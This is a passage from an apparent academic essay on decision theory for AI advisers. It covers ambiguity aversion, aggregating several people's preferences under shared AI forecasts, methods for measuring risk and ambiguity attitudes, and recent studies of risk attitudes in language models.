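A person can also look ahead and choose the best plan that she will actually carry out. Otherwise, she might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "black or yellow" later, then switch after the news and end up with the bet on "red or yellow" that she could have had without the fee. But looking ahead can also make her give up a better plan because she knows she won't follow it. The coin-flipper knows that she will stop after the first flip whatever happens, so she faces a single bet and refuses it. She gets 0, although her best plan was worth 21.9.

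Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that it makes no sense for a person to guard against her own later reasoning. A smoker who flushes away his cigarettes is resisting a craving that he cannot argue himself out of, but a person can change how she deals with ambiguity if she dislikes the consequences. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences that people keep after reflection, and that some people will keep their way of dealing with ambiguity. In his view, such a person turns down information because accepting it means losing control over her later choice, not because she dislikes information itself. If she could commit herself in advance, free information would never harm her, since she could commit to ignoring it.

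An AI agent could commit her in advance, either by buying both coin flips as one irrevocable package, worth 18.75, or by following her instruction to play again only after a loss, worth 21.9. But the second arrangement works only if the agent still plays again after she has lost $100 and tells it to stop.

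## Several people served by one AI

An AI that books separate trips for two people can use each person's own attitudes, but some decisions affect several people at once, as when a hospital's AI allocates a scarce medicine. People who all adopt the AI's probabilities agree on the facts, so if they also maximise expected utility, the AI only has to combine their values. This approach generally fails if they are averse to ambiguity, even when they share the same beliefs and the same degree of caution.

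### Weighted sums and shared forecasts

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that maximises expected utility and whose members all do so too. He also assumed the *Pareto principle*, under which the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem concerned lotteries with known chances. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, shows that it extends to uncertain states if everyone has the same probabilities. Leaving out a constant, the group's value for an option f is then

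V(f) = a₁·EU₁(f) + a₂·EU₂(f) + … + aₙ·EUₙ(f),

where EUᵢ(f) is member i's expected utility and aᵢ is the weight the group gives that member.

The theorem fails if people's probabilities differ. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Nora and Tom, who each value their own recovery at 1 and any other result at 0. They have the same illness, which comes in two strains, and a test will identify the strain tomorrow. Plan A gives the dose to Nora if it is strain 1 and to Tom if it is strain 2. Plan B does the reverse. Nora puts the chance of strain 1 at 1/4 and Tom puts it at 3/4, the same probabilities as in an example from Danan and colleagues.

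| | Value to Nora and Tom, on their own beliefs | Value to Nora and Tom, if the AI puts strain 1 at 0.6 | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.4 | one, whatever the strain |
| Plan B | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.4 and 0.6 | one, whatever the strain |

Both patients prefer plan B given their own beliefs, so the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer it too. But a group that weights them equally must be indifferent, since exactly one patient recovers under either plan. If the weights are unequal, plans that sometimes give the dose to nobody produce the same conflict. Philippe Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, because Nora and Tom agree for conflicting reasons. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, proved more generally that if people differ in both tastes and probabilities, a group that maximises expected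 utility can respect the Pareto principle only if everyone it gives weight to has the same probabilities.

A common AI forecast removes this obstacle. With the AI's 0.6, Nora prefers plan A and Tom prefers plan B, so there is no unanimous preference for the group to violate. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, which depend on how much Nora's recovery matters compared with Tom's. The sum also treats giving the dose to Nora outright as no worse than tossing a coin for it. Zuber cites Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that this leaves no room for giving people a fair chance.

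### The worst case for each person and for the group

Now suppose the AI knows nothing about the strain, and Nora and Tom both follow maxmin, judging each plan by its worst case. Both take every probability from 0 to 1 seriously, so their beliefs and caution are identical. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) gives a similar example with two outcomes, x and y, where one person values only y and the other only x. In the hospital, y is Nora's recovery and x is Tom's, and plan A gives one of these outcomes in each state.

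Nora values plan A at 0 because she gets nothing if it is strain 2, and Tom values it at 0 because he gets nothing if it is strain 1. Any weighted sum of their values is 0. But suppose the group also follows maxmin and gives Nora's recovery a weight of λ and Tom's a weight of 1 − λ. Plan A always produces one of the two recoveries, so it is worth at least the smaller of λ and 1 − λ to the group. With equal weights, it is worth 1/2. It can be worth 0 only if one patient has all the weight and so dictates the decision.

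Ignoring the weighted sum does not solve the problem, because the group would then violate the Pareto principle. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. One gives the dose to Nora, one gives it to Tom, and the other 98 throw it away. The lottery is worth 0.01 to each patient, so both prefer it to plan A. The group also values the lottery at 0.01, but it values plan A at 1/2, so it would choose plan A against both patients' preferences. The patients are cautious because they don't know which of them will recover under plan A, while the group is certain that one of them will. Like the regulator who settles many rescues at once, the group faces less uncertainty than the people it represents.

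Gajdos and colleagues prove a general theorem from four conditions on the group and its members:

- Everyone's ranking, including the group's, is complete, transitive and continuous.
- Everyone has a set of options that they rank by expected utility and that cannot hedge the others. For people who follow maxmin, these are the options with the same result in every state, including ticket lotteries.
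- If one of these options is strictly better than another as the result when an event occurs, changing what happens when it does not occur cannot make it strictly worse.
- For each member, there are two such options between which only that member has a preference. For Nora, these could be "Nora recovers" and "nobody recovers".

Under these conditions, the group respects the Pareto principle only if its value for options with two such results is a weighted sum of the members' values. If more than one member has a positive weight, each of those members must also be neutral towards uncertainty, meaning they find a mixture of two equally good options exactly as good as either one. Anyone averse to ambiguity therefore has either all the weight or none.

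The proof uses a number k that measures a person's attitude to an event E. For any two options f and g from the set that cannot hedge,

V(f if E, otherwise g) + V(g if E, otherwise f) − V(f) − V(g) = k·|V(f) − V(g)|.

If f is worth 1 and g is worth 0, k is the value of a bet on E plus the value of a bet against E, minus 1. The patient who valued a bet on her treatment at 0.3 and a bet against it at 0.5 has k = −0.2. Someone who maximises expected utility has k = 0, and Nora and Tom have k = −1. The group must have the same k as each member with a positive weight, because it can compare options that matter only to that member. Suppose Nora prefers f, Tom prefers g and the group is indifferent. For the group, the right-hand side is then zero. But the left-hand side, calculated as a weighted sum of Nora's and Tom's values, is k times a positive number, so k must be zero.

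This argument does not require people to have different beliefs or attitudes. Gajdos and colleagues also show that the smooth ambiguity model has the same difficulty, even if everyone has the same ambiguity function φ. If Nora and Tom give each strain a weight of one half and φ is the square root, each of them values plan A the same as a known 0.25 chance of recovery. Both would prefer a coin toss for the dose, but the group is certain of one recovery either way.

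Zuber extends the impossibility to a wide class of theories that includes the maxmin, Choquet and smooth models. A group in this class can respect a strong form of the Pareto principle only if it and all its members maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. He assumes that improving an option's outcome in any state makes the option strictly better. This is not true for someone in complete ignorance who follows maxmin, but the hospital example already covers that case.

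### A single number, a shared range and known risks

If the AI reports a single probability and the patients adopt it, maxmin reduces to expected utility and the weighted sum works again. This does not happen if they share a range of probabilities, however narrow.

| AI's report on strain 1 | Plan A to Nora | Plan A to Tom | Sum | A lottery for the dose that both prefer to plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
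| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nora 50%, Tom 50% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Nora 50%, Tom 50% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.9 | Nora 60%, Tom 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | none |

Exactly one patient recovers under plan A in every row, so the sum falls short of the group's total by the width of the range. That width also limits how much waste the patients would accept. If the range is 0.25 to 0.75, both prefer a lottery that gives each of them a 30% chance of getting the dose and wastes it 40% of the time. If the range is 0.55 to 0.65, they would accept a lottery only if it wasted the dose less than 10% of the time. The theorem applies equally to both cases, but in practice a group loses little by overruling people whose shared range is narrow.

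One AI can serve many people more easily if it gives each probability as a single number, so its developer has a reason to prefer single numbers even when the evidence supports only a range.

Known probabilities do not solve the problem for people with a risk function. Suppose each strain has a known one-half chance, and Nora and Tom both have r(p) = p², so each values plan A at 0.25. If the hospital can split the dose so that each patient has a partial recovery worth 0.4, both will prefer that. But whichever strain it is, splitting the dose gives a total of 0.8, while plan A gives 1. Two expected-utility maximisers would each value plan A at 0.5, so they would prefer the plan with the higher total.

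A group that cares about equality could side with the patients here, for example by adding the square roots of their utilities, but the conflict would then arise in other cases. Suppose a patient who gets no dose still recovers to a level of 0.5. Each patient now values plan A at 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so both prefer a certain 0.65. The square roots add up to 1.71 under plan A and 1.61 under the certain option, so the group prefers plan A.

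Zuber's theorem does not cover people with rank-dependent preferences, since it assumes that everyone maximises expected utility when probabilities are known. Gajdos and colleagues cite work by Blackorby and co-authors as showing that combining rank-dependent preferences is essentially impossible. *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin, 2004) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It requires the group to respect unanimity both before and after people know the state, and derives three impossibility results for subjective probabilities that may vary. If everyone shares the same probabilities, some versions of anticipated utility, Quiggin's original name for rank-dependent utility, remain possible. A common forecast therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that an AI can combine these people's preferences.

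### Giving up part of the group's rationality

The impossibility disappears if everyone ranks options with known chances the same way. Weighted sums then work even when people view uncertain events differently. This condition could fit investors who want only money and have the same utility for it, but not patients competing for a dose.

Another solution is to define the group's value as the weighted sum. Gajdos and colleagues show that this respects the Pareto principle but violates their condition about changing what happens when an event does not occur. The group may then prefer an option that is worse in every state. In the hospital example, it would choose the lottery that throws the dose away 98% of the time. I doubt that any hospital would accept such a rule, even if both patients asked for it in writing.

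### Counting only some agreement

The remaining proposals weaken the Pareto principle instead. Danan and colleagues motivate their version with the example of a country that has a fishing industry and a sector that makes environmental technology. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will wipe out the fish. The technology sector has designed an expensive defence that would save the fish in that case but reduce the catch if the sea warms less.

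Suppose the technology sector expects 2 degrees of warming and the fishing industry expects at least 4. The technology sector wants the defence because it would be paid to build it, and the fishing industry wants it because it fears for the fish. This is spurious unanimity, since the fishing industry would oppose the defence if it expected 2 degrees. Now suppose both accept a range of 2 to 4 degrees and follow maxmin. Both still want the defence, because the fishing industry focuses on the worst case. If a treaty allowed the fishing industry to fish in a neighbour's safer waters after a large rise, it would no longer want the defence. Danan and colleagues call this kind of agreement *spurious hedging*, because it depends on one side's need for protection against uncertainty.

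Their remedy, the *unambiguous Pareto principle*, counts a person's preference only if it holds under every prior in that person's set. This excludes the fishing industry's preference and Nora's preference for a 30% chance over plan A, since plan A might give her a 75% chance. The group can therefore keep plan A. If it is indifferent between plan A and a coin toss, it can still choose the coin toss to please both patients.

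Under this principle, the group's utility is again a weighted sum, and the group may use only priors in the set of every member with a positive weight. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a European climate policy. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50% and the British government puts it at 40 to 60%. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40 and 50%.

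This gives a lot of influence to people who are very sure of their estimates. If the British government were certain that the chance was 45%, the Commission would have to use exactly that figure or give Britain no weight. If the two governments' ranges did not overlap, the Commission would have to exclude one of them. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle, which applies only to options whose possible results everyone values the same way. It allows the group to use any weighted average of the members' priors.

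They also describe a rule by Xiangyu Qu that averages people's utilities and their sets of priors separately. The table compares the three rules, assuming equal weights for Qu's.

| Rule | France 10–50%, Britain 40–60% | France 10–30%, Britain 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous Pareto principle | 40–50%, or any part of it | none, unless the group ignores one government |
| The same, only where tastes agree | any part of 10–60% | any part of 10–60% |
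| Qu's separate averages | exactly 25–55% | exactly 25–45% |

Most of these differences disappear if everyone adopts the AI's range. Qu's rule then requires the group to use the whole range, while the other two rules allow any part of it, even a single number. Under those two rules, a group of cautious people could therefore show no caution, depending on which part the planner chooses. For people who follow Choquet expected utility, Qu's rule averages their capacities, so it does not separate belief from attitude.

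Danan and colleagues propose a further condition that links the group's caution to its members' caution. For each option, the group's aversion weight must lie between the lowest and highest weights among the members who find the option ambiguous. If Nora's weight is 1 and Tom's is 0.6, the group may use any weight from 0.6 to 1. An AI applying this rule would have to know both weights, which are difficult to measure separately from beliefs.

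### A range from outside the group

Some newer work takes the range of probabilities from outside the group, as belief substitution does. Li's *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (2022) studies a planner who knows everyone's attitude to known risks and has a set of reasonable beliefs, perhaps from expert advisers. Under the paper's criterion, the planner prefers option f to option g if, under some reasonable belief, g is worse for everyone than f is under any reasonable belief. Li proves that a maxmin planner satisfies this criterion exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and the planner's set of priors is the whole set of reasonable beliefs.

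The planner must then be cautious even if no member is. Suppose one treatment would cure every patient if the illness is strain 1, and the AI puts the chance of that at 0.3 to 0.5. An established treatment has a known 0.35 chance of curing them all. The planner must choose the established treatment, because 0.35 is higher than 0.3, the lowest chance the AI considers reasonable for the other treatment. This holds even if every patient prefers unknown odds, because the criterion uses the AI's beliefs and the patients' utilities but not their attitudes to ambiguity.

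In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a less decisive criterion, under which a planner ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every weighted average of the members' beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) treats this criterion as a special case of the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues, and notes that the criterion leaves some policies unranked. An AI that followed it would have to refer choices between those policies to someone else.

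An AI could also try to learn one attitude from the behaviour of the whole group, but there is reason for caution. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2025) considers a market in which everyone maximises expected utility but people disagree about the probabilities. If people can trade claims on every state and total resources are the same in every state, a single ambiguity-averse agent can represent the market. This representation matches the original prices and, after an adjustment to what each person starts with, the original volumes of trade. Adding an earlier stage of investment extends the result to uncertain total resources. An AI that fitted a typical customer to such a market could therefore find an aversion to ambiguity that no customer has. Giving everyone the same forecast would remove the disagreement behind this apparent aversion, but an AI that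 held the fitted attitude fixed would go on applying it.

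## What measurements show about people's attitudes and language models' attitudes

An AI can apply a person's attitude to uncertainty only if someone has measured it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that the new restaurant, which takes no reservations, has about a 50% chance of seating them. Nate tries the new one, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that chose for both would need to know their risk functions as well as their values and probabilities.

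One choice reveals little about a person's risk function. If the new restaurant is worth 2.4 times as much to Kate as the other, her booking shows that r(0.5) is at most 1/2.4, or about 0.42. She would therefore also turn down a 20% chance, but her booking doesn't show whether she would accept a 90% chance.

### Probability weighting in people

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles with sure amounts of money. They fitted the students' choices with the curve

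w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where w does the work of r for gains and γ = 1 gives w(p) = p. The median γ for gains was 0.61. With that value, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71.

The curve gives small chances of a good result more weight than their probability and large chances less, unlike the convex r(p) = p² of the patient examples. A patient with this curve who values partial recovery at 0.25 would switch to the risky treatment once the AI's forecast passed about 0.18, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would switch at 0.25. If she valued partial recovery at 0.7, she would wait for a forecast of about 0.89. A single degree of risk aversion cannot describe her, because she is bolder than the expected-utility maximiser in the first case and more cautious in the second.

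Other experimenters found the same shape with different values of γ. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho estimated 0.56 in 1994, and George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated 0.71 in 1996. The weight on an even chance is 0.39 when γ is 0.56 and 0.46 when γ is 0.71. If the new restaurant is worth between about 2.2 and 2.5 times as much as the other, the assistant's booking depends on which estimate it uses.

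In 2000 Mohammed Abdellaoui checked whether the shape of the weighting curve came from the formulas that researchers had assumed. He measured utilities with the trade-off method, used them to find each person's decision weights, and again found that people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. But people differ. In 2010 Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper analysed two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. About 80% of the participants departed clearly from linear weighting, to varying degrees, and about 20% behaved almost as if they maximised expected value. An assistant that gave everyone the average curve would misrepresent that 20% every time it made a risky choice for them.

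### Measuring ambiguity attitudes without knowing the beliefs

Attitudes to unknown odds are harder to study, because a low price for a bet may reflect either a dislike of ambiguity or a belief that the event is unlikely. In 2011 Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Laetitia Placido and Wakker first found events that each person considered equally likely. For example, they divided the possible changes in a French share index into ranges until the person was equally willing to bet on any of them. They could then work out the person's subjective probabilities and plot willingness to bet against them. They also used temperatures in Paris and in a distant country, and urns with known and unknown mixtures of colours. The curves differed between people and, for the same person, between sources of uncertainty.

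Baillon, Zhenxing Huang, Asli Selim and Wakker published a shorter method in 2018 that does not require knowing the person's beliefs. It needs three events, exactly one of which will happen, and six matching probabilities, one for each event and one for each pair. The table applies the method to two patients with different beliefs but the same attitude, each of whom may have any one of three subtypes of a disease.

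| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Her probabilities for subtypes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Matching probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.46 |
| Matching probabilities for "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" | 0.58, 0.52, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Average for single subtypes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average for pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The adviser sees only the matching probabilities. He calculates two indexes from the averages:

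aversion = 1 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.20,

insensitivity = 3 × [1/3 − (0.50 − 0.30)] = 0.40.

Someone with no ambiguity attitude would have averages of 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs, so both indexes would be zero. Insensitivity, the tendency to treat uncertain chances as alike, narrows the gap between the two averages.

The beliefs cancel because the probabilities of the three subtypes always add up to 1 and those of the three pairs add up to 2. Each patient's matching probability for an event E is 0.1 + 0.6 × P(E), so her average is 0.1 + 0.6/3 = 0.3 for the subtypes and 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5 for the pairs, whatever her P is.

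An adviser can therefore measure the attitude without first learning the beliefs that the AI will replace, but he still has to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose the AI gives "subtype 1 or 2" a probability of 0.4. If the two indexes stay the same, a treatment that cures those subtypes is as good to the patient as a known 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34 chance of a cure. But the insensitivity index may partly measure how little she knew. In the model with one central probability function and a degree of doubt ε, that index equals ε, and the two indexes together imply an aversion weight α of 0.75. If the AI's evidence reduces ε to 0.1 and α stays the same, the treatment is as good as a known 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.385 chance. If an established treatment offers a known 0.36 chance, the first assumption favors the established treatment and the second favors the other one.

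Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker tested their method with bets on a share index, putting some participants under time pressure. Time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion. This suggests that aversion is more stable, and that insensitivity partly reflects how well people can think about the odds at the time. If an adviser measures a patient's insensitivity during a rushed appointment, the result may reflect trouble thinking about the odds, which the patient would be glad to have the AI remove.

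### Separating belief from attitude in prices

Li and Wilde (2021), in *Separating the Effects of Beliefs and Attitudes on Pricing under Ambiguity*, measured beliefs directly. They showed 102 people in Frankfurt an urn with 100 balls, white or black in an unknown proportion, and a lottery that paid €3.75 if a white ball was drawn. Each person guessed the number of white balls, earning €2 if the guess was exact, and stated the sure amount they found as good as the lottery. They then stated a sure amount for a second lottery, with known odds, based on an urn with as many white balls as they had guessed.

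The difference between a neutral estimate and her guess measures the effect of her beliefs. The difference between her guess and her price for the known lottery measures the effect of her risk attitude, and the difference between her prices for the two lotteries measures the effect of her ambiguity attitude. Li and Wilde expressed each effect as a share of the price that someone with neutral beliefs and attitudes would give. In the table, a positive figure means that the effect lowers the price. The risk figures are the total effect minus the other two effects.

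| | Before any draw | After 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.7% | −8.3% |
| Risk attitude | about 2% | about −3% |
| Ambiguity attitude | 10.7% | −4.0% |
| Total | 13.4% | −15.2% |

Before any draw, the neutral price was about €1.88, and people on average asked for about 25 cents less, of which 20 cents came from ambiguity. Replacing their beliefs with an AI's before the draws would have changed almost nothing on average, because people were not generally optimistic or pessimistic. After watching 15 draws, people overpriced the lottery, partly because they were slow to update their beliefs. After a new draw, they moved on average only about 36% of the way from their previous guess to the observed share of white balls. Using the AI's beliefs instead would correct this error without changing people's attitudes.

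The disappearance of the ambiguity effect is harder to interpret. Li and Wilde conclude that people demanded less compensation because the draws had resolved some of the ambiguity. A fixed φ in the smooth model would produce the same pattern. But their conclusion assumes that each person's attitude is constant, so the result cannot confirm that it is.

The measurement itself may also contribute to the small negative figure. The reward encourages people to guess the most likely number of white balls, but the value of the lottery depends on the average number. Suppose someone who is neutral to risk and ambiguity starts by thinking every composition equally likely and then sees 6 white balls in 15 draws. The most likely number is 40 and the average is about 41.2. She will price the known lottery at 40% of the prize and the unknown one at 41.2%, so the subtraction gives an ambiguity effect of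 −2.9%, close to the average of −4.0% that Li and Wilde found. Their other method avoids this problem by estimating each person's whole distribution of beliefs and fitting the smooth model to it. With that method, they still find ambiguity aversion, and they show that ignoring beliefs biases the estimates of both attitudes.

### Agreement between methods and over time

An attitude that changes with the measuring method is a poor input for an AI. In 2017 Andreas Pedroni, Renato Frey and colleagues compared six choice-based methods of measuring risk preferences in 1,507 people. The methods gave inconsistent results for the level of people's risk preferences, how people ranked against one another, and the fitted parameters of cumulative prospect theory. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences while they answer, in which case there is no fixed preference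 for an adviser to discover.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion the same year, after giving 39 measures of risk taking to a group of the same size. Self-reports, such as how willing people say they are to take risks, shared a common factor that also predicted real activities such as smoking. This factor was highly reliable when 109 people took the measures again six months later. The self-reports correlated only weakly with the choice-based measures.

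The stable measure, a general rating of willingness to take risks, doesn't give an adviser an r(0.4) to put into a formula. Choices between gambles do, but a different set of gambles may give a different value. Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, which is a serious difficulty in medicine, where nobody can offer a patient real lotteries over recovery.

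An adviser can limit the harm from an uncertain measurement by checking how much the recommendation depends on it. The patient who values partial recovery at 0.25 should decline the risky option at a forecast of 0.15 and accept it at 0.30, whether her γ is 0.56 or 0.71. Her exact γ affects the recommendation only for forecasts between those two.

### Risk attitudes in language models

Any tendencies of the AI's own are more likely to affect the outcome when the measure of the principal's attitude is rough. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 language models on five tasks, each repeated 100 times. The tasks were to describe their attitude to risk, rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, choose among six gambles, divide money between shares and government bonds, and decide how much of $10 to bet. The bet had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance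 of winning two and a half times as much, so each dollar bet gained 15.5 cents on average.

The models differed widely, but most kept their rank when the stakes rose. In the shares task, the ranking at the original stakes explained 73% of the variation at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. In the other two tasks with varying stakes, it explained between 45% and 64%.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They report that a 10% rise in a model's score on questions about such conduct reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which started with the lowest score, changed the most.

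| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Average bet from $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Average bet from $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six gambles, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share of money in the risky asset, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The training changed what this model chose, but the reason is less clear. Its score for positive sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, so its caution may be part of a generally more negative tone, although sentiment in the other four models hardly changed. Across the wider set of models, a model's place in an independent safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in its risk ranking on the questionnaire.

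These tasks also do not identify a risk function. An average bet of $1.05 fits an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the final amount raised to the power 0.4, but it fits equally well someone with logarithmic utility who gives the 33% chance a weight of 0.36. If the chance of winning rose to 50%, the first would bet about $5.07 and the second about $1.88, assuming the second gives a 50% chance the median weight of 0.42 from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

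The models are also old. Ouyang and colleagues accessed the open models in January 2025, and the five they trained (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen 2.5 and the Mistral model) are all several generations behind, so their results should not be attributed to current assistants.

Later studies use stronger models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2 with 100 people. The tasks were flying a drone through unseen wind, assigning urgency to patients and dividing a portfolio. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a choice. The researchers sorted the choices into five categories from cautious to bold, fitted a curve from ratings to choices, and used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude.

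Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had only a weak and statistically unclear correlation with the other two rankings. The models also clustered in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. No model in the study therefore matched the attitudes of people at either end of the human range.

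Separating the danger rating from the decision comes close to separating belief from attitude. But a danger rating is not a probability, and one model's 60 may mean the same as another's 70. In the drone task, participants gave the rating after the flight had ended, so it cannot have guided their choices. The measure also combines everything that comes between the rating and the choice, including the utility a model assigns to a crash, so it mixes utility with r.

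In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18% and 23%. When the researchers raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to as many as 200, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back most and Gemini hardly changed. At tables with all six models, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

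These stable styles of play may not be attitudes to risk, because a player who overestimates weak hands enters as many pots as one who knows the odds and enjoys gambling. To tell these two players apart, the researchers would need each model's estimate of its chance of winning each hand. Newer versions have replaced GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the models in the drone study, so these recent rankings may not describe the systems people now use.

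### Changing a model's attitude

If a model can follow instructions about risk, its own attitude may not need to match the principal's. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues told each version of the Mistral model to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Before training, it followed the instructions, betting an average of $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 out of $10 respectively. After training on all three kinds of answer, it bet nothing under any instruction. In the shares task, its average allocation to the risky asset stayed between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 10 whatever the instruction.

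Prompts that describe a personality have had limited success in giving models a requested risk attitude. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) finds that GPT-4o chose between gambles as a risk-neutral agent would. Personality prompts shifted its fitted prospect-theory parameters but did not reliably produce the requested attitude. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, studied how far they could manipulate the risk aversion of models such as DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models matched human behaviour in some respects and departed notably from it in others. All of these models are now outdated.

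Training aimed at the attitude itself has a larger effect. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training models on a constitution, a written account of the character the developer wants. Before training, one model scored close to 0.5 on probes for risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking attitudes. A constitution written as declarations raised its risk-averse score from 0.53 to 0.95 and lowered its risk-seeking score from 0.51 to 0.21. A constitution written as procedures raised the risk-averse score only to 0.68. A control constitution that described a risk-seeking character raised the risk-seeking score to 0.80.

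The score on a separate probe for myopia also rose, from 0.33 to 0.70, with the declarative constitution. A developer who changes one attitude may therefore change others that the principal never asked about. Training of this kind gives the model the same attitude for every user, so Kate's assistant has the same curve as Nate's.

### Applying one person's attitude

Experiments on models rarely measure the two attitudes that the theories distinguish. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) estimates probability weighting together with risk preference and loss aversion, and finds that models of that period tended to overweight small chances, as people do. The more recent drone and poker studies don't estimate a weighting curve. They involve unknown odds but don't compare the models' choices with choices under known odds, so they cannot show ambiguity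 aversion. The method with six matching probabilities would work on a model unchanged, and a researcher could repeat it in separate conversations to check whether the indexes are stable.

Belief substitution requires a model to estimate the probabilities and then apply the measured attitude of the person it serves. No study discussed here tests this whole procedure. The closest is *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), which tested Llama and OLMo models. Both took more risks than models of human preferences predict, and they matched human preferences less closely in more complex tasks. Training on descriptions of people paired with data on their risk preferences made the models' generated parameters more human-like. But generating a plausible parameter for a described person is a different task from correctly applying a known person's parameter to a new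 decision.

A direct test would measure each person's utilities and r from one set of choices, have the AI forecast the results of new options, and compute a recommendation. The researcher would then present the forecasts to the person as known odds and check whether the person chose the recommended option. The main comparison would be with a version that leaves out r. The version with r might not do better, because the methods for measuring r disagree so much.

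An agent could also use the language model only for forecasts and leave the formula to ordinary software, which would apply r exactly. This would keep the model's own attitude to risk out of the formula, but caution can still affect its forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had versions of their models read transcripts of large companies' earnings calls and predict how much the companies would invest. Light or moderate training on harmless, helpful and honest answers sometimes improved the predictions, but heavy training made the model systematically underestimate investment.

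In belief substitution, that bias would count caution twice, once in the model's probability and again in the person's risk attitude. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.6 chance that the risky treatment works, and the model reports 0.45. A patient with r(p) = p² values the treatment at 0.36 if the chance is 0.6 and at about 0.20 if it is 0.45. The adviser therefore recommends the safe treatment, worth 0.25, although her own attitude favours the risky one given the evidence. Developers can detect this bias by checking the model's calibration, which they need to do before combining its forecasts with anyone's measured attitude.

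## Who should set the attitude: the person, the AI or its developer

An adviser who has measured a patient's risk function still has to decide whether to use it. The earlier patient with r(p) = p² values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.25 and no recovery at 0. The AI forecasts a 0.4 chance that the risky treatment will bring full recovery, while the safe treatment is certain to bring partial recovery. People who accept the forecast and her utilities can still disagree about the advice if they disagree about whose risk function belongs in the formula.

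| Who sets the attitude | Risk function | Risky treatment at 0.4 (safe treatment: 0.25) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | her own, p² | 0.16 | safe |
| Nobody, because her caution counts as an error | p | 0.40 | risky |
| The developer, with a neutral setting for everyone | p | 0.40 | risky |
| The developer, with a cautious setting for everyone | p³ | 0.06 | safe |
| A default, if nobody knows her attitude | the most cautious reasonable one, say p³ | 0.06 | safe |

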